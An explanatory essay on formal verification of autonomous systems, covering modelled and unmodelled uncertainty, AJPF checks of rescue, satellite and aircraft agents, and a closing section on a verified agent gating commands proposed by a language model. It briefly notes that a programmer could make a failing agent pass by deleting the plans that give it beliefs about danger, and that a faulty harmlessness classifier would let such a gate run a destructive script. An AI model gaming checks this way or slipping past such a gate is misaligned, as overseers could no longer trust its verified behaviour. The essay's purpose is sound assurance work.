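# Formal verification of autonomous systems: known unknowns, unknown unknowns and what proofs can cover

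## What a proof about a machine says, and two kinds of unknown

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an exhaustive search by computer, to show that a system meets a written requirement. An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do, with little human intervention, such as a driverless car, a survey drone or a rover on another planet. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) adds that such a system works in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The paper classes a robot in an assembly plant as automated, not autonomous, even though it may run all day without help, because its owners control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict every decision it makes. Nobody has that control on a public road, where there are also far too many possible situations to test one by one. Proof is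 attractive mainly because it can deal with infinitely many cases at once.

The cases a proof covers depend on what the people who made it wrote down. Every guarantee from formal verification has the same form: if the assumptions hold and the model is faithful, then the specification holds in every run. The model is a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, and the part that describes the surroundings is called the environment model. An assumption is a statement taken as true without proof. The specification is the requirement, written in a precise language, and a run is one possible history of the model from its starting state. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the field, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) stress that such guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system.

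A delivery robot crosses a large depot at 10 m/s. Its sensors and computer take 0.5 s to react to an obstacle, and in that time it travels 5 m. Its brakes then slow it at 5 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and deceleration b travels v²/(2b) before it stops, which here is 100/10, or 10 m. The robot therefore needs 15 m in all. If it starts to react whenever a stationary obstacle is 15 m ahead, a few lines of algebra prove that it never drives into one.

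Now suppose the floor is wet and braking falls to 2 m/s². The braking distance becomes 100/4, or 25 m, and the total 30 m. A robot that still follows the 15 m rule has only 10 m left once its brakes engage, and it hits the obstacle at about 7.7 m/s. The algebra was right, but its braking assumption is false on a wet floor. The engineers can fix this by replacing the single value with a range and proving that the robot stops within 30 m for every braking value from 2 to 5 m/s². Weaker braking always means a longer stop, so a proof for 2 m/s² covers the rest of the range. Braking is now a known unknown, because nobody knows its value in advance but the model includes the range of possible values.

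Suppose a crate slips off an overhead conveyor and lands 8 m in front of the robot. The model has variables for speed, delay, braking and the distance to a stationary obstacle on the floor, but none for objects in the air. The "for every" in the proof covers only the possible values of those variables, and no combination of them describes a falling crate. If nobody on the team thought of the conveyor, the crate is an unknown unknown.

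### How engineers produce a guarantee

In model checking, a program checks the specification in every reachable state of a model. For the robot, an engineer would divide position and speed into finite steps, list the possible moves of the robot and changes in the floor, and let the tool follow every branch. If a branch ends in a collision, the tool returns it as a counterexample, a specific run that violates the specification. Given a 20 m rule and braking between 2 and 5, it might return a run with braking at 3, in which the robot needs almost 22 m to stop. The engineer can see from the counterexample what to fix, which is often not possible from a failed attempt at a proof. But the number of states grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with ten values each already make ten billion combinations, so engineers simplify their models or check only runs up to a fixed number of steps.

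Theorem proving builds a logical proof that the specification holds, and a computer checks each step. The remark that weaker brakes always mean a longer stop is a small piece of such a proof, because it covers infinitely many braking values without checking each one. The method therefore suits continuous motion, where a search through separate states would never finish. It usually takes more human work, because people have to find the facts the proof depends on.

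Verifying a large system requires dividing the work. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers verify each part separately, under assumptions about the other parts. For example, one team proves that a robot's vision software reports an obstacle within 0.5 s, and another proves that the brakes stop the robot in time, assuming the report arrives within 0.5 s. The two results combine only if the first team's proof establishes what the second team assumed.

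A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while a deployed system runs, whether a stated condition still holds. The robot could measure its deceleration each time it brakes and raise an alarm when it drops below 2 m/s². Leahy and colleagues use nearly the same example to show the limits of monitoring. The monitor can detect that a vehicle no longer slows as it should, but it cannot choose between braking earlier in future, stopping altogether and driving only in less hazardous conditions. Somebody has to design and verify that response, called a fallback. Checking a proof's assumptions during operation is now a research area of its own, though a monitor can only check conditions that somebody has written down.

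### Unknowns that fit inside the model

Engineers usually write a known unknown into a model in one of three ways. They can use a range, such as braking between 2 and 5 m/s², for a quantity whose limits they know. For behaviour that follows no rule anyone can state, such as a pedestrian's, they can leave the choice unrestricted. At each step the pedestrian may stand still or walk in any direction, and the specification has to hold whatever happens. They can use a probability when they have data on how often each outcome occurs. If braking falls to 2 m/s² in one stop out of a thousand and is 5 m/s² otherwise, the guarantee for the 15 m rule becomes "the robot stops in time with probability 0.999". This is weaker than a guarantee about every run, and it adds the assumption that the one-in-a-thousand figure is right.

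Models can represent more uncertainty than this, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a hierarchy of them. The simplest are plain transition systems, which list states and moves. Markov decision processes add chance. Partially observable versions add a machine that cannot observe its whole state, and the highest level allows for probabilities that are themselves only roughly known. In the talk *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, separates uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about it. Someone who knows a coin's exact bias still cannot predict the number of heads in 100 tosses. Someone who has just picked up the coin does not know the bias either, but can learn more about it by experiment. In the terms used here, both are known unknowns, because the model has a symbol for the bias and a rule for the tosses.

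A range also covers causes that the engineers did not have in mind. They may have chosen the value 2 with water in mind, but the proof holds equally for oil, worn tyres or a spilled sack of rice, as long as braking deceleration stays above 2 m/s². The model could cover the crate too if it let the distance to the nearest obstacle jump to any value at any moment, but then the theorem would no longer hold. A model checker would at once return a run in which an obstacle appears 1 m ahead, too close for the robot to stop. A wider model covers more situations but requires a weaker specification or a slower robot, or makes a proof impossible. Rushby favours moving some way in this direction, because weaker assumptions about the world leave less to be wrong about. The designs become more complicated, but formal verification is good at handling complicated designs.

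A current study applies "for every" to a whole landscape. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, fixed the flight rules of a drone on a three-dimensional grid. The drone heads for its destination, climbs one cell when an obstacle blocks its next step, and sidesteps when a no-fly zone does. The unknowns are the height ceiling and the position and size of each obstacle and no-fly zone, all within stated bounds. If Θ stands for the set of environments within those bounds, the property is:

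For every environment θ in Θ, and every run of K steps that follows the flight rules in θ, the drone stays safe and lands at its destination.

To test this, they used Z3, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical constraints, to search for an environment and a run that break the requirement. If no such pair exists, the property holds for all of Θ.

On a grid of 100 cells a side, with two obstacles, two no-fly zones and 30 steps, Z3 found that no violation was possible. The bounds kept every obstacle and no-fly zone at a y-coordinate of 38 or more, and the drone's path never went beyond 28. The theorem is true but rather weak, because the bounds had already cleared the route. In another case the authors allowed obstacles and no-fly zones near the route, and Z3 took 0.41 s to produce a counterexample, a no-fly zone from 12 to 20 in x and from 0 to 6 in y that lay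 across the first leg. The flight rules were the same in both cases, so the verdict depended on what the authors let Θ contain. Larger worlds also take longer to check. Within four hours per grid, the authors completed 39,051 checks of the favourable kind on a grid of 25 cells a side, and 2,285 on one of 125.

Ul Ain and colleagues acknowledge what their model leaves out. Obstacles do not move, the drone has no speed, and the check covers only grid points, so a drone that clipped a mast between two points would still pass. No variable represents another aircraft crossing the route. Anyone planning a real flight can check whether the obstacles stay still, because the paper states that assumption, but they cannot check an unknown unknown this way because it is not written down.

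### Unknowns that the model has no place for

The terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" were in use decades before Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary with whom many people associate them, used them at a February 2002 news briefing about Iraq and weapons of mass destruction. The biochemist Melvin Calvin used both in a 1962 address, and by 1968 they were in use in American weapons procurement, where engineers shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks". In 1979, an engineering consultant giving evidence to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining defined known unknowns as conditions that people can foresee but cannot quantify, and unknown unknowns as conditions that past experience gives no reason to expect. Formal verification allows a narrower definition, in which a known unknown is represented in the model and an unknown unknown is missing from it because nobody thought of it.

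Leahy and colleagues, writing for a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, use the term in this sense and regard unknown unknowns as a major obstacle to verifying autonomous systems. Engineers usually verify a requirement against a model of the system and its surroundings. Modelling a feature of the surroundings is "inherently impossible" if they don't know it exists, so the designer has to fall back on expectations about what could happen. The group says this does the most harm when a machine works in a setting it was not designed for, when the setting changes over time, or when the machine itself changes the setting. As an example of the last case, depot staff who learn that the robot always stops for people may begin to walk in front of it. The robot's good performance would then have made the proof's assumptions about how people behave out of date.

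This argument is about knowledge, so faster computers do not weaken it. It leaves open how much of the world a good team can foresee, and researchers differ in how confident they are about that. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write in their introduction that formal methods bound the uncertainty arising from unknown physical environments and so assure that autonomous systems will not misbehave. Given their own remark about models and actual systems, that can only mean the uncertainty somebody has put into the model. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues are more guarded in *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report on three workshops of American researchers. They hold that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that the surroundings of autonomous systems may change abruptly and unexpectedly. They ask engineers to state explicitly what a guarantee does not cover.

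One way to rely less on the environment model is to prove less about the system. In a 2013 article on agent programs, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster propose proving what a machine chooses, given its beliefs, and leaving aside what then happens in the world.

### How a valid proof can mislead

A machine can fail even when the proof about it contains no error. Formal verification establishes what Rushby calls formal correctness, which means that one description of a system satisfies another. Assurance is a wider concept, meaning justified confidence that the real system will do its work without causing harm. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) divides it into four claims: (1) the requirements match what the customer wants, (2) the assumptions describe the world correctly, (3) given those assumptions, anything that meets the specification also meets the requirements,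 and (4) the system as built follows the specification. Proof can help most with the last two, which compare one document with another. The first two compare a document with someone's intentions or with the world, and no calculation can make that comparison.

The depot robot can go wrong in each of these ways. A robot that never moves would satisfy its specification, "never drive into an obstacle", which also doesn't mention stopping dead in front of a forklift truck. The assumption that braking is always 5 m/s² is false on a wet floor. The crate is a missing variable. The machine may also differ from the model. If the reaction time was 0.5 s on the developers' computer but is 0.8 s on the cheaper one in the product, the robot needs 18 m to stop instead of 15 m. Rushby lists the compiler, the operating system, the libraries and the hardware among the possible sources of such differences.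 False assumptions and missing variables both concern the world, but they call for different remedies, because an inspector can test each assumption on a list but can't find a missing variable that way.

On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped towards the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London because some tanks were critically low on fuel, and the crew landed at Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel-control computers, each with backups, and a rule that the healthier one should control the data line. Both computers had faults. The one selected by the rule couldn't send data, and the backups stayed off because the computers had not both reported failure. Rushby classifies the software as correct but imperfect.

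On his page at SRI International, Rushby gives a similar reading of the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A system called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer. Boeing first designed it to act only when the wing met the air at a steep angle and an accelerometer also registered high forces. Boeing later dropped the force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS in routine flight. As far as Rushby knows, the software did exactly what its requirements demanded, so a proof of the code against those requirements would have succeeded.

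These two cases fit a broader pattern. In 2013, Rushby traced all aircraft incidents due to software to flawed requirements rather than coding defects, though he allowed that other industries might differ. If he is right, proof offers the least help with the problem that causes these incidents. Engineers have systematic ways to look for hazards, but Rushby sees no way to prove that they have found them all.

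What a proof can add, then, is confidence, and Rushby shows how to put a number on it. Let p be the probability that a system is free of faults, where a false assumption or a wrong requirement counts as a fault. Let q be the probability that a faulty system fails on any one occasion of use. The probability of surviving n occasions is then:

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

Let p be the probability that a system has no faults, and q the chance that a faulty system fails on any one use. If p is 0.9 and q is one in a thousand, the chance of 10,000 uses without failure is about 90 per cent. If p is zero and q is unchanged, it is less than one in 20,000. A faulty system's chance of avoiding failure shrinks towards zero as use continues, so over a long working life the chance of no failure depends almost entirely on p. A proof raises p by removing doubt about the logic. Doubt about what the model leaves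 out remains, and it limits how far any further proof of the same model can raise p.

### Sorting scenarios for road vehicles

The car industry has built the idea of unknown scenarios into a standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which deals with vehicles that cause harm although nothing in them has broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers what it calls functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits in what sensors and software can do. Its examples include an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the motorway, and a vehicle that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it. The standard applies to all levels of driving automation, from driver assistance upwards, and leaves deliberate attacks to a separate standard. ISO is preparing a second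 edition, which had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to a depot robot with the 15 m rule, the four areas look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: dry floor, obstacle 20 m ahead | Area 2: wet floor, obstacle 20 m ahead |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an event nobody considered, which does no harm | Area 3: the falling crate |

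Engineers try to move scenarios out of the hazardous column, and to move the crate they must first find it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026) describes how a simulator generates layouts until one makes the navigation software break a safety limit. That layout starts in area 3, moves to area 2 once engineers record it, and moves to area 1 after they change the design and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can add the crate to a model in the same way, with a new variable and a new proof, but only after someone has thought of it or a simulator that includes falling objects has generated it.

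The standard does not require proof for whatever remains in area 3. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria they have set, and must keep monitoring vehicles in the field. Such a criterion might be one accident in a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The evidence is therefore statistical and can include harm from causes that nobody has identified.

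Developers can also limit the conditions they are responsible for. The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. A proof treats these conditions as assumptions, and a vehicle that detects it is leaving them can hand over to a driver or stop. ISO lists the domain as unlimited only at Level 5, the highest level of automation. Leahy and colleagues would like to extend the idea beyond roads, for instance to robots in people's homes, but they note that engineers still lack methods for distinguishing a machine that has left its domain from one whose domain was badly described to begin with. When the crate lands, the floor is dry, the speed is right and the lights are on, so every condition on the robot's list holds and a monitor that checks the list detects no problem.

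## Aircraft, satellite and rescue agents: proving the choice instead of the outcome

The crate defeats the depot robot's proof because that proof is about what happens in the world, namely that the robot never hits an obstacle. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Michael Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) set out to prove only that the program controlling a machine never chooses an option it believes to be dangerous. One practical reason is that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what effect an action will have.

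Their other reason comes from how people judge each other. A pilot who considers the available information and competently picks the safest course counts as safe, even if something unforeseen then goes wrong. Regulators who approve an aircraft rarely examine the pilot's motives. They assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. When a program replaces the pilot, engineers can prove this instead of assuming it, because they can read the program's goals and check every choice it could make.

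### The layer that decides

The approach only works if a machine has a separate component for its important decisions. Michael Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a common design with three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as engines and sensors, which engineers test in real surroundings. The middle layer controls continuous motion, and engineers check it with mathematical analysis and simulated tests. The top layer is an agent, a program that makes the occasional large choices, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster formally verify this layer. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a given destination by itself, and the agent acts only when the aircraft needs a new destination or something unexpected happens.

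Exhaustive search suits an agent because the agent's decisions depend on a small number of yes-or-no facts. The pressure in a fuel line can take any value, but the agent only needs to be told whether it has fallen below a threshold. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a satellite in which a separate program, the abstraction engine, turns sensor readings into statements such as "thruster x is broken" and passes them to the agent. The proof takes those statements as given, so it doesn't cover a badly chosen threshold.

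Both papers use rational agents, which are programs with explicit reasons for what they do. Such an agent keeps a list of beliefs about itself and its surroundings, and the list may be incomplete or wrong. It also has goals, and the ones it is actively pursuing are its intentions. These terms are metaphors, since a belief here is a database entry that anyone with access to the program can look up.

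The group writes its agents in Gwendolen, a programming language designed for verification. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of plans, and each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of things to do. One plan for a robot that searches rubble for survivors looks like this:

`+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) } ← +found`

The plan's trigger is the goal of leaving the area. Its condition is that the robot believes it is at square (X,Y) and that there is a human on that square. If both hold, the robot adds the belief that it has found someone. This new belief triggers another plan, which sends a message to a second robot, which lifts rubble. In each cycle, the program takes in perceptions and messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next step. If the robot does something odd, an investigator can find out which plan it followed and which beliefs satisfied the condition.

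### How AJPF explores every execution

The group's model checker, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), extends Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine. The machine records each point where the program could have taken another path, then backs up and tries the alternatives. Gwendolen runs on top of Java, so AJPF can check the agent program itself instead of a separate model of it.

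Michael Fisher and Dennis explain the search with a tiny program in their lecture slides, *Verifiable Autonomy*. A variable x starts at 1, 2, 3 or 4, chosen at random, and moves one step at a time towards 2. The requirement is that x equals 2 at some point. The checker builds a watcher for the opposite, "x is never 2", and steps it through each run. There are four runs: 2 alone, 1 then 2, 3 then 2, and 4 then 3 then 2. The watcher fails on all of them, so the requirement holds. A run on which it succeeded would be a counterexample.

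The search represents an agent's surroundings as random choices. Each time the rescue robot requests its perceptions, a small test environment randomly includes or omits "human here". AJPF explores both possibilities and, when there are several perceptions, every combination of them. Users don't have to specify how likely a combination is or whether it makes physical sense. When Dennis and colleagues checked a cruise-control agent, the search included moments when the driver appeared to be braking and accelerating at once. They point out that a faulty sensor could report this.

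The requirements combine ordinary logic with a few extra symbols. □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment, now or later". B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends". An ordinary safety requirement has the form □¬bad, or "nothing bad ever happens". The group weakens it to □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening". The central property of the 2013 article concerns the choice of goals, and applies at every moment:

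B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

In words, if the agent believes that achieving the goal φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. This principle guides the choice of what to check, but engineers cannot enter it directly into AJPF. In the specification language that Dennis and colleagues define, B can apply only to a single fact, such as "the area is empty", and not to an if-then statement. The actual checks concern specific choices in individual programs.

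### The rescue robot

The rescue robot searches a grid for a survivor after an earthquake. The requirement is that it leaves only for a good reason:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

AJPF confirmed, for every pattern of seeing and not seeing a human, that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot could still abandon a survivor whom its sensors missed under the rubble. Michael Fisher, Dennis and Webster do not count that as an error in the agent, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

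A rescue service would want to know whether the robot finds people. Dennis and colleagues show how to get there by adding assumptions to what AJPF has proved. On a grid of three squares by three, AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then assume that:

- the robot believes it sees a human exactly when it is on the same square as one
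- the robot believes it is on a given square exactly when it is there
- the human stays on one square.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees a human. The AJPF result implies that it will at some point believe it is on the human's square. The movement assumption implies that it really is there, and the sensor assumption implies that it then believes it sees a human. This contradicts the supposition, so the robot must at some point believe it sees a human. When it does, the sensor assumption implies that the robot and the human are on the same square. An automatic prover confirmed the argument for the small grid.

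The argument fails if the survivor can crawl. They may move from a square the robot has not yet visited to one it has already searched, and the robot then leaves, wrongly believing that the area is empty. The robot still meets its own requirement, but the link between its beliefs and the survivor no longer holds. The authors wrote that link as a formula, so a rescue team can see what it would be relying on.

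AJPF can show that the robot that lifts rubble will try to free a person it has been told about, but not that the rubble will ever be clear. The group therefore proves that if the lifter always comes to believe the rubble is clear after it forms the intention to free someone, then a message from the searcher eventually leads it to believe that the person is free. To combine the two robots' results, the group also assumes that every message from the searcher arrives.

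### The satellite that tried to go to two places

The satellite agent is a better test of the method because the group had written its software for another project without planning to verify it. Each satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If a line breaks, the escaping fuel can push the satellite off its path. The agent should then switch to the other line and plan a new route.

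No proof can show that the satellite always stays on its path, since that would require surroundings in which nothing ever knocks it off. Michael Fisher, Dennis and Webster prove a weaker property:

□(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◇I on_path)

Whenever the satellite believes it has left its path, it eventually intends to return. Engineers have to establish separately whether its sensors will detect that it has left.

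Some attempts at verification failed and revealed bugs. If a message told the satellite to take up a different position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to move to two places at once. Dennis and colleagues describe other cases, such as a report of a newly broken thruster after the satellite had given up its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster that reported a second fault. They added plans to handle these. Before the model checking, they had tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that caused hardware failures at chosen moments, and on physical satellites in a laboratory, which they could push off course by hand. These tests missed the errors, probably because the errors required two events to occur in a particular order, whereas an exhaustive search tries every order.

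It is also slow. Dennis and colleagues ran these checks on a dual-core laptop:

| What AJPF checked | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite comes to believe it is holding the middle position in a line | Plans and positions, no faults | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, despite a repairable fault | Also a fault in thruster x | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| A satellite comes to believe it is in position or has a broken thruster | Also faults in thrusters x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
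| A lead agent comes to believe that four satellites have formed a line | Replies from the four | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The lead agent changes the formation from a square to a line | Replies from the four | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These are small numbers of states by the standards of model checking, but AJPF has to execute real agent code to produce each one.

The team proved the result about repairable faults for thruster x only, because the conditions for y and z made the search too large to finish in reasonable time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fault in thruster y, although the team knew one could happen and reported the omission.

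The results in the table also rest on assumptions. The simplest case assumes that the agent receives a plan whenever it asks for one, and that it always believes it is in position after carrying out a plan. If we also assume that the satellite is in the middle of the line whenever it believes it is, the result becomes a claim about where the satellite actually is. Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee that every plan will succeed, and suggest attaching probabilities instead.

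### The aircraft and the Rules of the Air

An unmanned aircraft in civil airspace has to behave at least as safely as one with a pilot. Nobody can write down everything a good pilot does, but Britain's Rules of the Air set out part of it. Webster, Michael Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, chose three rules from a document of about 15,000 words. An aircraft must turn right if another approaches head-on and they might collide. Near an aerodrome, it must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. It must not taxi without permission. The first rule became:

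□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The agent had 44 plans and satisfied all three requirements. The team then introduced a typical programming mistake, giving collision avoidance and navigation equal priority instead of putting collision avoidance first. Near an aerodrome, the faulty agent would start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault. The team had also written a simpler version for SPIN, a standard model checker, which verified each rule in milliseconds. AJPF took minutes or hours because it was checking a program with explicit beliefs and goals.

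The aircraft also shows how a verified agent can be wrong. Suppose the oncoming aircraft begins to roll to its left. The unmanned aircraft should now turn left as well, because turning right would take it towards the other. The verified agent would have turned right. It received only the message that an object was approaching, so no combination of its perceptions could describe an aircraft about to turn left. Webster and colleagues added the other aircraft's intention to the sensor messages, wrote new plans and changed the formula to require the agent to turn left if the other aircraft turns left, and right if the other turns right or its intention is unknown. They then verified the new version. This is the same step as adding a variable for the falling crate.

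*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a follow-up by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, raised the number of properties to 23, some of them drawn from interviews with aviation experts. A single formula stands for three different rules about collisions, one of which forbids flying so close to another aircraft that a collision might result. The formula requires that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it has switched to its emergency-avoidance mode. To get from the formula to the rule against flying too close, the authors explicitly assume that the sensors detect every intruder, that the route planner finds a safe way round it and that the flight controls follow the route. Most of what keeps two aircraft apart is therefore assumed, not proved, and proofs about the motion itself need other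 methods.

### What the list of perceptions covers

AJPF's results cover every combination of the listed perceptions, whatever its cause, just as the braking range covers both oil and water. For example, dust on the sensor and a software error both leave the rescue robot's agent without the perception "human here".

The list of possible perceptions is also more reliable than an engineer's list of hazards, which can always miss one, because the agent can receive only perceptions that some part of the software can send. For the satellite, Dennis and colleagues took the list from the code of the abstraction engine, which contains every statement the engine can pass to the agent. However, they did this by hand and shortened the list to keep the search manageable. They also let perceptions change only when the agent acts, as though its reasoning took no time. They left out corrupted messages and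 unknown senders, so the results about groups of satellites do not apply to a group under attack.

Even a complete list does not cover an event that may produce no perception or a false belief. If the depot robot had an agent of this kind, with the single perception "obstacle ahead", AJPF could prove that the agent always orders the brakes when it believes there is an obstacle ahead. When the crate lands 8 m in front, the agent orders the brakes, but the robot still hits the crate. If the crate lands on top of the robot, no perception changes and the agent does nothing. The theorem holds in both cases, even though the falling crate is an unknown unknown, because it covers only the agent's choices and not what happens in the depot.

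Michael Fisher, Dennis and Webster distinguish between an agent that knowingly chooses danger and one that does so unknowingly, because its picture of the surroundings is imperfect. This overlaps with the distinction between known and unknown unknowns, terms they do not use, but it is not the same. "Unknowingly" describes the agent's ignorance, and the engineers may know what the agent does not. Everyone involved with the rescue robot knows that a sensor can miss a buried survivor, so this is a known unknown for them, even though the robot that leaves the survivor behind does so unknowingly.

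### Is it enough never to be knowingly unsafe?

After an accident, investigators who know that the agent never chooses what it believes to be dangerous can concentrate on how it came to have a false belief. The authors also think the public would regard a robot that caused harm deliberately as worse than one that did so by accident, and that few safeguards would work against deliberate harm.

This is a weak standard of safety, though, because an agent can meet it through ignorance. The central formula restricts the agent only when it believes that a goal leads to something bad. An agent with no beliefs about danger satisfies the formula whatever it does, and a programmer could make a failing agent pass by deleting the plans that give it such beliefs. The same article sets a higher standard for human pilots, who have to take into account all the information they have access to, so a pilot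 who never looked out of the window would not meet it.

Requirements about gathering information can repair part of this problem. One of Webster and colleagues' airmanship properties says that the agent will always eventually check again for messages from air traffic control. An engineer can also require a positive belief before the agent acts. For example, the cruise-control agent may accelerate only if it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front, so it holds back when it doesn't know. Neither kind of requirement ensures that the agent's beliefs are true. Michael Fisher, Dennis and Webster separate the question of whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are, and their article deals only with the first.

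Michael Winikoff, a computer scientist at the University of Otago, had already argued in *Assurance of Agent Systems* (2010) that research on verifying agents was too narrow. He accepts that proof has a role, but objects that researchers prove small programs correct against convenient specifications and leave out people, hardware and their own hidden assumptions. He cites MacKenzie's analysis of roughly 1,100 deaths caused by computer failures up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers accounted for over 90 per cent of them, and software errors for no more than 3 per cent. The figures are old, but they fit with Rushby's finding that problems with aircraft software usually lie in the requirements.

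To show how assumptions hide, Winikoff wrote a program for a robot that collects rubbish on a grid, and then proved it correct. The proof uses a measure of the work left to do:

M = h/2 + Σw

Here h is the amount of rubbish the robot is carrying. For each square, w is the amount the robot believes is there. If the robot has not sensed the square yet, w is one more than the most any square can hold. Picking up, dropping and sensing all reduce M when they are needed, and the robot never makes two moves in a row. M must therefore reach zero, and at that point the robot is carrying nothing and believes every square is clean.

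The proof assumes that there is at least one bin and that the robot's beliefs match the grid. Winikoff ran the program from starting positions where they did not match. If the robot wrongly believed that a square was clean, it never went there, and stopped with rubbish still on the grid. If it wrongly believed that a clean square had rubbish, it kept trying to pick the rubbish up forever. Testing all 35,840,000 starting positions on a two-by-two grid took just under 44 minutes, but 100 random tests were enough to expose both errors.

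Dennis and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. One of their stated aims is to make assumptions explicit, so anyone can question one like "the robot believes it sees a human exactly when there is one". Their random perceptions would probably also have caught the endless loop, because they include cases in which an action does not have its expected effect. They have no answer to the robot that stops too early. AJPF can prove properties like "the robot stops only if it believes the grid is clean", but this one holds even in the run that leaves rubbish behind. Winikoff's remedy is to state the goal in terms of the grid itself, which forces engineers to ask why the robot's beliefs should be accurate. He would then support the claim with a mixture of proof, testing and risk analysis. He and Michael Fisher later co-wrote a roadmap for regulators with others, *Towards a Framework for Certification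 of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, so the disagreement seems to have been mostly about emphasis.

### "Very likely be wrong"

Michael Fisher's later work pays more attention to what the agent does not know. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues noted that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that will not change during the machine's life. They doubt that this holds for complex autonomous systems, and they want the agent to carry a description of how its own parts should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and stop relying on it. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to catch, and is a more direct source of false beliefs.

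He put the point most bluntly in the title of a talk at a robotics workshop, *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur* (2023). Engineers may simplify their description of the surroundings to suit their tools, by accident, or because they cannot make it complete. He advises stating the assumptions, checking them with a runtime monitor and having a fallback for when one fails. He adds that a failure in one component may undermine assumptions made when verifying another.

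He also asks engineers to verify what a system will do when it meets the unforeseen, because he sees little point in autonomy otherwise. They can do this as long as the unforeseen event has an effect they did foresee, such as a violated assumption or a sensor that stops reporting. For example, they can verify the satellite's response to "thruster x is broken", whatever the cause. But if an event changes nothing the system can measure, nothing can trigger a response.

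### Agents built on language models

Many current software agents run on language models, and AJPF cannot check them in the way it checks Gwendolen programs. Michael Fisher, Dennis and Webster chose rational agents partly because the reasons behind a neural network's actions are often opaque, and a language model is a neural network. A language model has no list of beliefs for the B in a formula to refer to. It can output a statement that it believes a command is safe, but that statement need not match whatever produces its next action. Engineers also cannot list its perceptions, because its input is free text.

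The method could still be useful if a small verified agent sat above the language model. Michael Fisher described a similar arrangement in a 2014 interview, Muehlhauser's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. In his group's designs, planning happens in separate modules below the agent, and the agent calls them and chooses among the plans they return. He also mentioned robots with a "governor" that assesses each proposed action before the robot takes it. A language model could do the planning. Suppose it proposes commands for a company's computers, and a Gwendolen agent decides whether to run them. With A for the action the agent has just taken, the requirement might be:

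□(A run ⇒ (B harmless ∨ B approved))

The agent runs a command only if it believes that the command is harmless or that a person has approved it. The search would be short because only these two beliefs vary. The agent's small size also fits Michael Fisher's advice in the interview to keep the verified part as small as possible, because an agent's rules stay fairly readable as their number grows but proofs about them do not scale as well.

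Another program has to read each proposed command and decide whether the agent should believe it is "harmless". If that program wrongly approves a script that deletes files in a roundabout way, the agent runs the script and the requirement still holds. For the satellite, the equivalent step was comparing a pressure reading with a threshold, which engineers can test thoroughly. Judging what an arbitrary command will do is much harder, and developers may well give that job to another language model, whose errors the proof would not cover either.

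## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving safety against an unpredictable pilot

Webster and colleagues assumed without proof that their unmanned aircraft's avoidance manoeuvres would keep it clear of other aircraft. Airliners already carry equipment that advises pilots on such manoeuvres. André Platzer, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues set out to prove when that advice works.

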